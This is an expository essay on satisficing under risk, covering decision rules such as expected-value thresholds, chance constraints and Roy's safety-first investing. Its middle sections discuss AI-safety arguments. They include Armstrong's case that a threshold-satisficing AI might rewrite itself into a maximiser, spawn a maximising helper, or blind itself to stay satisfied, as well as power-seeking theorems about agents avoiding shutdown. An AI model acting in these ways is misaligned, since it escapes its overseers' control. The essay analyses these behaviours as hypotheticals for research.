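# Satisficing under risk: thresholds on expected value and the probability of having enough

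## What does "good enough" mean when the outcome is uncertain?

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough rather than holding out for the best. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, introduced the term, which combines "satisfy" and "suffice". In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) describes a cafeteria customer who wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first meal in the line that meets this standard, while an optimiser keeps looking until the line or the time runs out and then takes the best meal on offer.

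Unlike the customer, who can see the food before choosing, a saver who picks a pension fund cannot see the pension, so "good enough" is no longer a clear instruction. One fund might be certain to pay slightly less than the saver needs. Another might well pay enough, but with a real chance of paying nothing. A reasonable person could call either fund good enough, or neither. The saver needs a more exact standard for uncertain options, and several possible standards lead to different choices of fund.

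### Simon's rule

Herbert Simon proposed the idea of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), but he didn't name it until a year later, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). He was criticizing the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can compute which option takes him highest on his scale of preferences. Simon saw no evidence that people make such computations in complex choices, and he looked for procedures that require less of them.

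Simon's main simplification is to score each outcome as either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory), instead of using many grades. Someone selling a house may treat any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a threshold the aspiration level. This scale ignores the fact that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon defended it in two ways. First, offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject each one and never chooses between the two prices. Second, where extra money matters less the more of it there is, a two-value scale can be a fair approximation of the seller's real preferences.

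Under uncertainty, an option may lead to more than one outcome, and Simon's rule then has two steps. The decision maker first identifies the satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them, which guarantees a satisfactory result. The rule doesn't use probabilities, although Simon includes them in his general framework. A single unsatisfactory possible outcome therefore disqualifies an option, whether that outcome's probability is one in two or one in a billion.

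A chess player can satisfice by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. On finding a forced mate, the player makes the move without checking whether another move also mates. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. Looking ahead sixteen moves, eight on each side, there are roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but examining fewer than a hundred was enough.

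The demand is much harder to meet outside chess, for two reasons. The first is ignorance. A person may initially be unable to rule out any outcome for any option, and then no option passes until more information narrows the possibilities. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) therefore restricts the procedure's usefulness to cases where the decision maker can connect each option with only a limited set of consequences. The second reason is chance, which information does not remove. Studying a fair coin does not make it certain to land heads. Surgery, a long drive, a business loan and even staying at home all have some possible result that anyone would call unsatisfactory, so the rule, read literally, excludes nearly every option.

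In *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, Güth (2008) formalizes the demand that an option be good enough in every state of the world, and shows how it can be impossible to meet. The decision maker sets an aspiration for each state, and an option is satisficing only if it meets all of them. His example is an investor who divides a sum between a safe bond and a risky asset. Suppose the sum is 100, the bond pays back 1.05 for each unit invested, and the asset pays back 1.50 in a good state and 0.50 in a bad one. An investor who wants at least 110 in both states cannot get it, because the bond alone yields 105 and every unit moved into the asset makes the bad state worse. If the investor will settle for 100 in the bad state and 109 in the good one, putting 9 in the asset and the rest in the bond is enough, since it yields just over 100 in the bad state and just over 109 in the good one.

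People can find plans that meet their aspirations in every possible future when they set those aspirations themselves and the futures are few. In one experiment that Güth reviews, participants planned their saving for four possible futures (a short or a long life, with a low or a high later income). They earned what they had aspired to only if their plan secured it, and otherwise received only a fee for turning up. After the first round, nearly all of them had plans that met their aspirations in every future. In earlier investment experiments, where there was no penalty for missing an aspiration, usually no more than half did. This is some evidence that people can use the rule, though the experimenters had described every possible future beforehand, and people don't have such a list in real life.

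Simon knew that his procedure might find no acceptable option. When that happens, he wrote, people lower their aspiration level or look for further options. He had given students and friends a problem in which one alternative could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability of either. Many refused to limit themselves to the alternatives he had given them and tried to invent safer ones.

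In both responses, the decision maker still insists that every possible outcome be satisfactory, and changes either the standard or the list of options to make that possible. The decision maker could instead keep the standard and ask only that an option be probably satisfactory, or satisfactory on average. This needs a few more concepts.

### Values, probabilities and averages

The outcome value, X, is a number that measures the worth of the result. It might be money, years of life, or a score on some broader scale of how well things turn out. X is uncertain when the decision maker chooses. The threshold, T, is the level of X that counts as good enough, so it plays the same role as Simon's aspiration level. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is.

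The expected value of an option, E[X], is the average of its possible outcome values, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. The bet's expected value is half of −10 plus half of 20, or 5 euros, but nobody who takes it once will win 5 euros. An option's expected value can be a result that is certain not to happen, which matters when someone sets a threshold on expected value.

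Utility is easy to confuse with outcome value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the utility of an outcome as a measure of how far it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives, and expected utility as the probability-weighted average of these utilities. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), which discusses computer programs that search for short solutions to puzzles, illustrates the difference with a choice between a certain solution of 55 moves and a coin flip between solutions of 10 and 90 moves. Fewer moves are better, and the coin flip averages 50, so it has the better expected length. But a cautious decision maker might give the 10-move solution a utility of 1, the 55-move solution 0.6 and the 90-move solution 0. The coin flip then has an expected utility of only 0.5, so this person takes the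 55-move solution, which Hansson and Mayer describe as good enough for such a person. Someone desperate for a short solution might rate 55 moves at only 0.1, and would choose the coin flip.

So the same lengths and probabilities can support either choice, depending on how much the decision maker cares about each difference in length. Some rules for "good enough" are expected-utility maximisation with an oddly shaped utility function, but stating them in outcome values first makes their recommendations easier to see.

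All of them assume that the probabilities are known. Artinger and colleagues use "risk" only when the agent knows the options, their possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome. They use "uncertainty" when the agent cannot even list the possible outcomes. Setting a sensible requirement in that case is a different problem.

### What to measure, and what to do with the measure

A person who wants to satisfice under risk has two independent decisions to make about the rule. Treating them as one causes much confusion about satisficing.

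The person has to choose a measure to compute for each option. The familiar one is expected value, which depends on the size of every shortfall and surplus, so a large surplus in one outcome can make up for shortfalls in others. The probability of sufficiency, P(X ≥ T), is the probability that the outcome value X is at least the threshold T. It depends only on whether the outcome reaches T, so a near miss is as bad as a large shortfall, and a large surplus is no better than exactly enough. Capped expected value, E[min(X, T)], is the average after every outcome value above T is replaced by T. It depends on the size of a shortfall, as expected value does, but gives no credit for a surplus. It equals T minus the average shortfall, where an outcome that reaches T has a shortfall of zero.

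The person also has to decide what to do with the numbers. They can set a bar and treat any option that reaches it as acceptable, or they can look for the option with the highest number. Someone who looks for the highest number is a maximiser, whatever the number measures.

Three measures and two uses make six rules:

| Measure | Accept any option that reaches a bar | Take the option that scores highest |
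|---|---|---|
| Expected value, E[X] | Expected-value threshold: E[X] ≥ T | Maximise expected value |
| Probability of sufficiency, P(X ≥ T) | Chance constraint: P(X ≥ T) ≥ p | Maximise the probability of sufficiency |
| Capped expected value, E[min(X, T)] | Bar on capped expected value: E[min(X, T)] ≥ b, with b no higher than T | Maximise capped expected value |

Simon's rule belongs in the left-hand column. It is nearly the same as a chance constraint with p set to 1, and a bar on capped expected value becomes the same rule when b equals T. Outcomes above T count only as T in that average, so they can't compensate for outcomes below T, and the average reaches T only if the probability of a shortfall is zero. Lowering p or b relaxes the requirement that all outcomes be good enough.

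Simon described the left-hand column in the language of linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under limits. A plan is feasible if it stays within the limits, such as those on labour and steel, and optimal if it is the best of the feasible plans. One can treat the payoff as another limit, requiring only that it exceed a given amount. Once a plan meets all the limits, there is no need to find out whether a better one exists.

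The top right-hand cell, maximising expected value, is the ordinary rule that satisficing is supposed to replace, and it does not involve T. The two cells below it are harder to classify. An agent who maximises the probability of sufficiency wants only to have enough, yet searches for the option most likely to provide it. Artinger and colleagues count such models as a form of satisficing under risk. Their example is a 1968 model by Karl Borch, in which the decision maker seeks the course of action least likely to lead to bankruptcy. They observe that this amounts to maximising the average score on Simon's scale of ones and zeros. If a satisfactory outcome scores 1 and any other scores 0, an option's average score is its probability of being satisfactory. They also call such models coarse, because it seems odd to value every outcome above the threshold equally.

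Schmidtz would not call this agent a satisficer. For him satisficing is a stopping rule, and the satisficer stops looking only because the option in hand is satisfactory. A shopper who stops because the likely gain from visiting more shops is no longer worth the effort is still optimising, with the effort of searching included in the calculation, even if she buys the same coat a satisficer would. Schmidtz also separates satisficing from having moderate wants, since how much a person wants is different from how they pursue it. Someone whose idea of enough is to be a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer, and someone who wants very little can pursue it as an optimiser.

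Schmidtz's distinction fits the grid well. The size of T represents how much the agent wants, and the column represents how the agent pursues it. An agent in the lower right-hand cells may therefore have a modest T and still be a maximiser. There seems little point in arguing over which cells count as "satisficing", as long as it is clear which cell is under discussion, because the rules in different cells lead to different choices.

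A bar can also be set by maximising. In an appendix, Simon calculated the acceptance price that a house seller should set each day to maximise the expected sale price. It equals what the seller can expect to get by rejecting today's offers and setting the price optimally from tomorrow on. To an observer, this seller looks like a satisficer who takes the first good enough offer. But calculating the right price requires nearly complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, and Simon thought that real sellers start high and adjust to the offers they receive.

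### Three options and a threshold of 10

A small example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose T is 10 and there are three options. Option A gives 9 for certain. Option B gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Option C gives 100 with probability 0.15 and otherwise 0.

| Option | Outcome values | Expected value | Probability of sufficiency | Capped expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
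| A | 9 for certain | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| C | 100 with probability 0.15, otherwise 0 | 15 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for B and 0.15 × 100 = 15 for C. Option A has a probability of sufficiency of zero because its 9 is below the threshold of 10. Capping outcomes at 10 changes only option C, whose 100 now counts as 10, so its expected value falls to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Subtracting the average shortfalls (1 for A, 4 for B and 8.5 for C) from 10 gives the same capped values.

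Under an expected-value threshold of 10, only C is acceptable, since A falls short by one and B by four. An agent who wants only enough must therefore take a long shot with an 85% chance of yielding nothing. An agent who maximises the probability of having enough picks B, and one who maximises capped expected value picks A. Each of the three options is therefore right under some reading of "10 is enough".

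Which options a chance constraint accepts depends on where the agent sets p. At p = 0.5, only B is acceptable. At p = 0.1, both B and C are, and the rule does not choose between them. Nothing is acceptable at p = 0.95 or at p = 1, which is Simon's own demand. The result of setting a bar b on capped expected value similarly depends on its level. Only A passes at b = 8, both A and B pass at b = 5, and nothing passes at b = 10.

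Which option seems sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. If they are coins and a ferry ticket costs 10, a traveller with 9 coins is as stuck as one with none, so B is the natural choice. If they are days' worth of food for a ten-day trip, nine days' food is almost enough and ninety surplus days' food is useless, so A looks much better than the others. Option C makes most sense when a surplus is useful, for example because the agent can share it or save it for other occasions, but then it is less clear that 10 was really enough. Choosing a measure therefore means judging what shortfalls and surpluses are worth, which the threshold alone does not settle.

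In this example, the choice of measure matters more than whether the agent maximises it or applies a threshold. Maximising expected value and applying the expected-value threshold both select C, while maximising the probability of sufficiency and applying a chance constraint at 0.5 both select B. Maximising and applying a threshold can lead to different choices when more options are available. Suppose a new option gives 10 with probability 0.61 but takes a great deal of extra work that X does not record. An agent with a chance constraint at 0.5 may stay with B, but an agent who maximises the probability of sufficiency has to switch to the new option, and then switch again if somebody offers 0.62.

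The example also shows how much can depend on the exact value of T. If no option passes, Simon's decision makers lower their aspirations, so let T fall from 10 to 9. Option A now reaches the threshold for certain, so it satisfies Simon's original demand and every chance constraint, and its probability of sufficiency is the highest possible. It also still has the highest capped expected value, at 9 against 5.4 for B and 1.35 for C. Every rule that uses either of these two measures therefore accepts A, though a rule with a low bar may accept other options too. Maximising expected value, however, ignores T and still picks C, with 15 against 9 for A. The expected-value threshold now permits A but still permits C, and it gives no reason to prefer A, even though A is certain to yield enough and C has an 85 per cent chance of yielding nothing.

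## What does a threshold on expected value allow?

An agent with an expected-value threshold T accepts any option whose expected value is at least T, and can then stop. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), a short forum post, gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips, values each one at one unit, and has a threshold of 9. Once the machine is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, their expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it can stop. A machine that maximised the expected number of paperclips would try to turn the whole universe into them, and one that maximised a score with a ceiling might count its ten paperclips over and over.

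Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, saw the appeal of such a machine but argued that people should assume it is about as dangerous as a maximiser, because it might rewrite itself into one. The rule also has two simpler problems, even for an agent that cannot change itself. It allows very long shots, and it doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes.

### Long shots

A commenter on Armstrong's post wrote the machine's aim as min(E[X], 9), where X is the number of paperclips. The score is the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9. Suppose the machine can take a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise none. The expected number is 10, so the gamble scores 9, the same as nine paperclips for certain. The machine is therefore indifferent between the two, even though the gamble will almost certainly produce no paperclips.

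The commenter thought it more natural for a satisficer to use E[min(X, 9)], the capped expected value. The two formulas differ only in where the cap goes. E[min(X, 9)] caps the gamble's enormous prize at 9 before averaging, so the gamble scores 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, practically nothing, while the nine certain paperclips still score 9.

A prize of T/q won with probability q has an expected value of T, however small q is. A threshold of T on expected value therefore sets no lower limit on the chance of success unless something else limits the size of the prize. If every outcome is worth between 0 and some maximum M, an acceptable option must have at least a T/M chance of yielding something. With a target of 9 and at most 90 paperclips, that minimum is one in ten. Capped expected value counts no outcome for more than T, so a bar of b on it requires at least a b/T chance of getting something, even with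 no limit on prizes. If b is 8 and T is 9, that minimum is eight in nine.

Someone who thinks that expected value measures how good an option is may not mind this, and would prefer the gamble, with its average of 10, to the nine paperclips. But a person who asks for nine paperclips because nine is enough usually wants to end up with nine. The rule can even require the long shot when the safe options fall slightly short of the threshold, as in the earlier example where 9 for certain failed a threshold of 10.

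The discussion under the post shows how easily people confuse the two requirements. Another commenter imagined a choice between twenty paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomically large number and a 10% chance of none, and expected the satisficer to take the twenty. Someone replied that both options pass, so the satisficer is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker. The commenter objected that the gamble has a 10% chance of failing to satisfy. The gamble does have a 10% chance of producing too few paperclips, but the agent's requirement applies to the expected number of paperclips, so the gamble meets it whatever the outcome.

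One repair is to require that the expected value stay above T in the future as well. That would seem to favour the twenty certain paperclips, since the gamble might leave the agent with nothing. According to a reply in the same discussion, however, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching T. Expected value depends on what the agent knows, so it never falls if the agent learns nothing more. The agent could therefore meet the requirement even if it failed to produce the paperclips, as long as it didn't find out.

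### Which acceptable option?

A maximiser's rule leaves the choice open only when two options tie for first place, and exact ties between real strategies are rare. A satisficer's threshold rules out the unacceptable options, but it often leaves many acceptable ones and doesn't determine which of them to choose.

In a second LessWrong post, from March 2015, Armstrong called this the real problem with satisficers. He imagines an agent whose utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips. Beyond 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips the utility function becomes stranger, and eventually it includes a tiny reward for human frowns. The agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5, which it can reach within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip.

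But the agent can do many other things, provided that the button gets pressed. It could turn itself into a device that only presses the button. It could release a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of paperclips, or of nearly anything else. For example, if pressing the button makes the world slightly bluer, a maximiser of blueness will press it, and if it makes the world slightly less blue, a maximiser of the opposite goal will. All these plans reach 0.5, so they all meet the agent's goal. Armstrong concluded that people imagine a satisficer doing the minimum required, although nobody has specified what "minimum" means, and that a designer who wants this behaviour has to build it in deliberately.

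One reader asked why the agent would do any of these things unless it gained something by them. A worker who wants to keep a job in a paperclip factory, but would rather be writing stories, makes just enough paperclips to avoid dismissal. This describes many people well, but the worker's utility function includes other interests, so the worker is maximising a total in which paperclips stop mattering much after a certain number. The agent in the button example has no other interests, and a threshold alone doesn't give it any.

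A plan with a serious harm can still pass a threshold on expected value if it also brings a large enough benefit, or a small chance of an immense one, because the threshold applies to the average of the outcomes' total values. Counting a harm as bad, such as turning the universe into cream cheese, makes a plan fail only if the designer has thought of that harm and weighted it heavily enough.

Simon's house seller and Schmidtz's cafeteria customer avoid the difficulty by taking the first acceptable option. This rule is enough to settle the choice when the order of the options is set from outside, as it is when buyers arrive one by one. A machine that generates its own plans also determines their order. If it starts with short and simple plans, it will probably find the button before the cream cheese, but then its safety comes mostly from the design of the search rather than from the threshold.

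Other tie-breakers bring maximising back. A participant in the 2011 discussion remarked that one usually wants satisfaction quickly. The reply was that the designer should then state this, which produces an agent that maximises the inverse of the time until it is satisfied. Choosing the acceptable option with the least effort or the highest probability of sufficiency also brings maximising back. Some of these tie-breakers may be good, but each can favour its own kind of extreme action, since the quickest way to get nine paperclips, for example, might be to steal them.

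A commenter on the 2011 post suggested an agent that must secure enough of several things at once, because people care about hundreds or thousands of things and it would be hard for a plan to provide enough of many of them while ruining all the others. The reply was that several thresholds reduce to one. If the agent needs N₁ of the first good and N₂ of the second, it can take the smaller of the two surpluses, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), and require the expected value of that minimum to be above zero.

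This reduction is not exact, again because it matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. Suppose an expedition needs more than 9 units of food and more than 9 of water, and a coin flip will bring it either 20 units of food and no water or 20 units of water and no food. The expected amount of each is 10, so the plan meets both thresholds. Yet the smaller surplus is −9 however the coin lands, so the plan fails the combined test. Separate thresholds on expected amounts therefore allow a plan that is certain to leave the expedition without either food or water. The combined test is stricter and, in this case, much more sensible. Under either test, the agent still has to choose among the plans that pass.

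### Turning into a maximiser

Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts from a comparison between two agents that care about the same quantity, U. At every decision, the maximiser takes the option with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So, leaving aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser,

E[U, if the agent maximises U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U].

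If a satisficer has a strategy that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the work to its new self. Armstrong argued that rewriting is the easier way if the strategy is complicated and the machine can change its own code simply.

The inequality proves less than the title of the post claims. It shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer whenever remaining a satisficer is, but a satisficer has no general reason to prefer the option with the higher expected utility. Commenters objected that an agent whose expected utility is already above the threshold has nothing to gain by changing. One reply was that an agent content to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. That doesn't follow, because the agent's expected utility takes into account the work it will do later. If it stopped working, its expected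 utility would drop below the threshold and it would have a reason to start again.

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which an agent that remains a satisficer misses its own threshold. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses them. A satisficer would accept the 9 because they meet the threshold, so before the toss Sally's expected number is 8.5, which is too low. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would refuse the 9 and take the 10, because this raises her expected number to exactly 9.

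The case assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable prize. She might instead choose at random between the two prizes she could have after winning, since both are acceptable, but this isn't enough either.

| How Sally chooses after winning the toss | Paperclips if she loses | Average paperclips if she wins | Expected number before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable prize | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
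| Picks at random between the two prizes | 8 | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Takes the larger prize | 8 | 10 | 9 |

BruceyB called the situation contrived, and it also depends heavily on where Sally's bar is set. If her bar were 8.5 or lower, she could stay as she is. If it were higher than 9, she couldn't reach it even by becoming a maximiser. At exactly 9, the bar equals the best average anyone can get from this game, so any agent with such a bar has to act like a maximiser to meet it. Even then, Sally doesn't need to become a maximiser for life, because raising her bar to 10 for the evening would have the same effect.

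She may not need to change. Another participant pointed out that her trouble comes from judging single acts. If she judges whole policies before the toss, she compares "accept the 9 if I win" with "refuse the 9 if I win", finds that only the second reaches her threshold, and sticks to it after the toss. An agent that follows updateless decision theory already behaves this way, because it acts on the policy that looked right in advance and doesn't decide again when it learns something new.

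Armstrong took this as further support for his view and added to the post that such a satisficer would behave as a maximiser anyway in many situations. He also thought that one with limited computing power might rewrite itself in case it couldn't work out every policy beforehand. A commenter replied that the policy-judging satisficer remains closer to the original than to a maximiser, because when several policies pass, it can still choose among them in its original way. This seems right, since with a bar of 8.5 both of Sally's policies pass and she is free to accept the 9. The pressure to maximise depends on how close the bar is to the best the agent can achieve.

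Another objection is that Armstrong's satisficer is badly specified. Its utility function always favours more paperclips, and it has a separate instruction to be content with a certain level. A critic in the thread compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and is subject to the law but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes, since such a man would not stay honest for long. The critic wanted satisfaction to be part of what the agent values. One of his suggestions, an agent that rejects averages that are too high as well as too low, would actively avoid becoming a maximiser.

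If Sally instead gave no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, her capped expected value would be 8.5 (half of 8 plus half of 9) whether she accepted or refused the first prize, so she would gain nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser, and he and the critic eventually agreed that their dispute was mostly about words. The choice of design still matters, because an agent with only a threshold on expected value would have a reason to rewrite itself in Sally's position, while one with a capped utility function would not.

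Even an agent with no reason to become a maximiser might create one. One commenter on the post thought this a bigger problem than the agent's rewriting itself. Building a helper that gathers as much of something as possible is often an easy way to get enough of it, and the helper may carry on after its maker is satisfied. Preventing the agent from changing its own code would not prevent this. A counterargument in the same thread was that a satisficer may do better by asking for little, because an attempt to take over the world would provoke resistance and might fail. That is plausible where people can resist. Neither consideration follows from the threshold itself, which allows both the modest request and the helper as long as their expected values are high enough.

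### Choosing at random

A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option a satisficer picks, so general claims about what satisficers do require a further assumption about how they choose. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) assume that the satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from all the options whose expected utility is at least t. The probability that it picks an option from a given set is therefore the number of acceptable options in that set divided by the total number of acceptable options.

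Their main illustration comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player has three possible final outcomes: death by a ghost, an apple, or a cherry. Getting either fruit requires surviving the ghost. Suppose the agent's utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six possible orders, the ghost has the value 0, so only the fruits pass and the agent is certain to survive. In the other four, one fruit has the value 0, so the ghost and the other fruit pass and the agent survives with probability one half.

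So two of the six orders make survival more likely than death, four make them equally likely, and none makes death more likely. (A caption in the paper gives two-thirds as the share that strictly favours the fruit, but for the satisficer the correct share is one third, and the rest are ties.) Turner and Tadepalli describe such results by saying that the agent "tends to" choose from the larger set. This means that, among all the versions of any utility function that result from reassigning its values among the outcomes, those that make the larger set more likely are at least n times as numerous as those that make the smaller set more likely. Ties don't count. Here n is 2, because there are two fruits and one ghost, and the condition is met because two versions favour the fruits and none favours the ghost.

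The general result has the same form. If swapping the labels of outcomes can match the smaller set of options with n separate parts of the larger set, without changing the options available overall, then the n-to-one tendency holds for the satisficer. This is because the satisficer's choice depends only on expected utilities, not on what the outcomes are. If some utility function made the ghost more likely than the fruit, swapping the values of the ghost and the apple would give the apple the chance that the ghost had, and swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry would do the same for the cherry. Every utility function that favoured death would therefore have two counterparts that favoured survival. The proof works for any agent whose choice depends only on expected utilities, including one that maximises expected utility or even minimises it. The paper calls such agents retargetable,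 because changing the utility function redirects them from one outcome to another.

Changing the bar in the Pac-Man example shows how little it contributes.

| Bar | Outcomes that pass | Versions favouring fruit | Versions favouring the ghost | Ties | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

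In the last row only the best outcome passes, so the satisficer is a maximiser. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the average chance of survival over the six versions is two-thirds in every row. Making the agent less demanding therefore doesn't make it any less inclined to stay alive.

In the technical sense used here, an agent "seeks power" when it moves to states from which it could do well on average across a wide range of goals. This roughly means keeping its options open, and doesn't require controlling anybody. Staying alive in Pac-Man counts, because a dead player can't reach anything else. If survival opened up five hundred copies of the options available through death, the tendency toward survival would be at least five hundred to one.

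The random choice is also among final outcomes, and the agent then steers toward the one it picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would soon meet a ghost, but one that picked a random ending and could reach it would usually have to survive first. The result therefore matters most for capable planners, and Turner and Tadepalli accept that a tendency over immediate actions is less worrying. They also list other cases where the result is no cause for concern, such as an agent whose aims match human interests. For example, one might want a map-making robot to avoid being switched off.

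### What the count leaves open

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind support the fears people attach to them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe, and a 2021 model by Turner and colleagues, about agents that act optimally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on the 2021 model, and Thorstad expects many of his objections to it to apply to its extensions too. When the agents are satisficers, some of these objections apply better than others.

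Thorstad first objects that the theorems prove the wrong thing. The argument that AI threatens humanity needs the claim that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. The 2021 theorem and its extensions show at most that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His objection applies unchanged to the satisficing result. An agent that stays alive to collect a cherry has done nothing alarming, and it would take a further argument to show that agents would seize resources from people.

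His second objection uses a variation he calls the Dreamland Problem. The 2021 theorem treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and compares it with rooms in which the agent can reach several states. Thorstad replaces the single state with a large network of harmless ones, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never get out. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most versions of a reward function favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. In that case, we could also learn little about shutdown by counting states.

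The difficulty is worse for a satisficer that chooses at random, because the way outcomes are counted changes what it does. Suppose death is one of three outcomes in Pac-Man, and the threshold is so low that all three pass. The chance of death is then one in three. If death by each of the four ghosts counts as a separate outcome, the chance rises to four in six, although the game hasn't changed. A maximiser isn't affected, since four copies of an outcome are no better than one. The random satisficer needs a principled way to decide what counts as a single option, which its definition doesn't provide.

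Thorstad's third objection is that counting versions of a utility function reveals little about an agent that has a particular one. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning the values favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit any. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad connects this with the role of designers. The risk depends on the goals that people will actually give an AI system and on how well training instils them, but the theorems assume almost nothing about how people choose those goals.

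Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so that most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad is right that this goes well beyond what they prove. Their proof gives equal weight to every reassignment of values, and nobody has shown that training errors are distributed that way.

The third objection is in one respect weaker against satisficers. Thorstad can ignore the number of crimes open to him because he acts on the option he values most, but the number of bad options does affect what an agent does if it draws at random from everything above a bar. Suppose one harmless plan and ninety-nine destructive ones all reach the bar, as they might in the button example, where the agent's utility function takes no account of cream cheese. The agent then picks a destructive plan with probability 0.99,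 without any change to its utility function. A maximiser with the same utility function might also do something terrible, but only if a terrible plan ranked first, however many such plans there were. Lowering T doesn't protect against the random satisficer, since every plan that passed before still passes and others may join them. Its designer would have to make the outcome value reflect the damage, or replace the random draw with a better way of choosing.

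## What happens when the aim is to maximise the chance of having enough?

An agent that maximises the probability of having enough, P(X ≥ T), does not favour the long shots that a threshold on expected value allows, because a tiny chance of an enormous prize gives it only a tiny chance of having enough.

Investors and planners have used this aim since the 1950s for situations where falling short of some level means bankruptcy or a failed project. It makes an agent cautious when enough is easy to reach, but makes it gamble, sometimes with everything it has, when enough is harder to reach.

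### Safety first

In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule of this kind for investors. The investor names a level of wealth, d, that would be a disaster, and picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of ending at or below it. Chiu, Wong and Li's version of the rule, in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (2012), also requires expected final wealth to be at least d.

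Roy's investor doesn't know every possible result of each portfolio and its probability. The investor knows only the expected result, m, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how far results typically lie from that average. If m is above d, a general theorem called Chebyshev's inequality then puts an upper limit on the chance of disaster:

P(X ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)².

The investor minimises this limit by picking the portfolio with the largest (m − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the expected result m and the disaster level d.

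Suppose a steady fund turns 100 into 104 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a growth fund turns it into 110 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the disaster level is 90, the steady fund's average is 2.8 standard deviations above it and the growth fund's is 2, so the investor picks the steady fund. If the disaster level is 100, the steady fund's average is only 0.8 standard deviations above it and the growth fund's is 1, so the investor picks the growth fund. "Safety first" can therefore favour the more variable investment.

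Chebyshev's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape. When Fred Hanssmann proposed the probability of survival as an investment criterion in 1968, *A Comment on “Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion”* replied that Roy had already reached the same result without assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

Because the upper limit is so general, it can be far above the actual probability. With a disaster level of 90, the limits are 12.8% for the steady fund and 25% for the growth fund. If returns do follow a bell curve, the actual probabilities are about 0.3% and 2.3%. Ranking portfolios by the limit can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a third fund pays either 92 or 148 with equal probability. Its average is 120 and its standard deviation is 28, so disaster is only 1.07 standard deviations below the average and Roy's investor ranks the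 fund last, although an investor who knew the full distribution would rank it first because it can never fall to 90.

### Satisficing as an objective for planners

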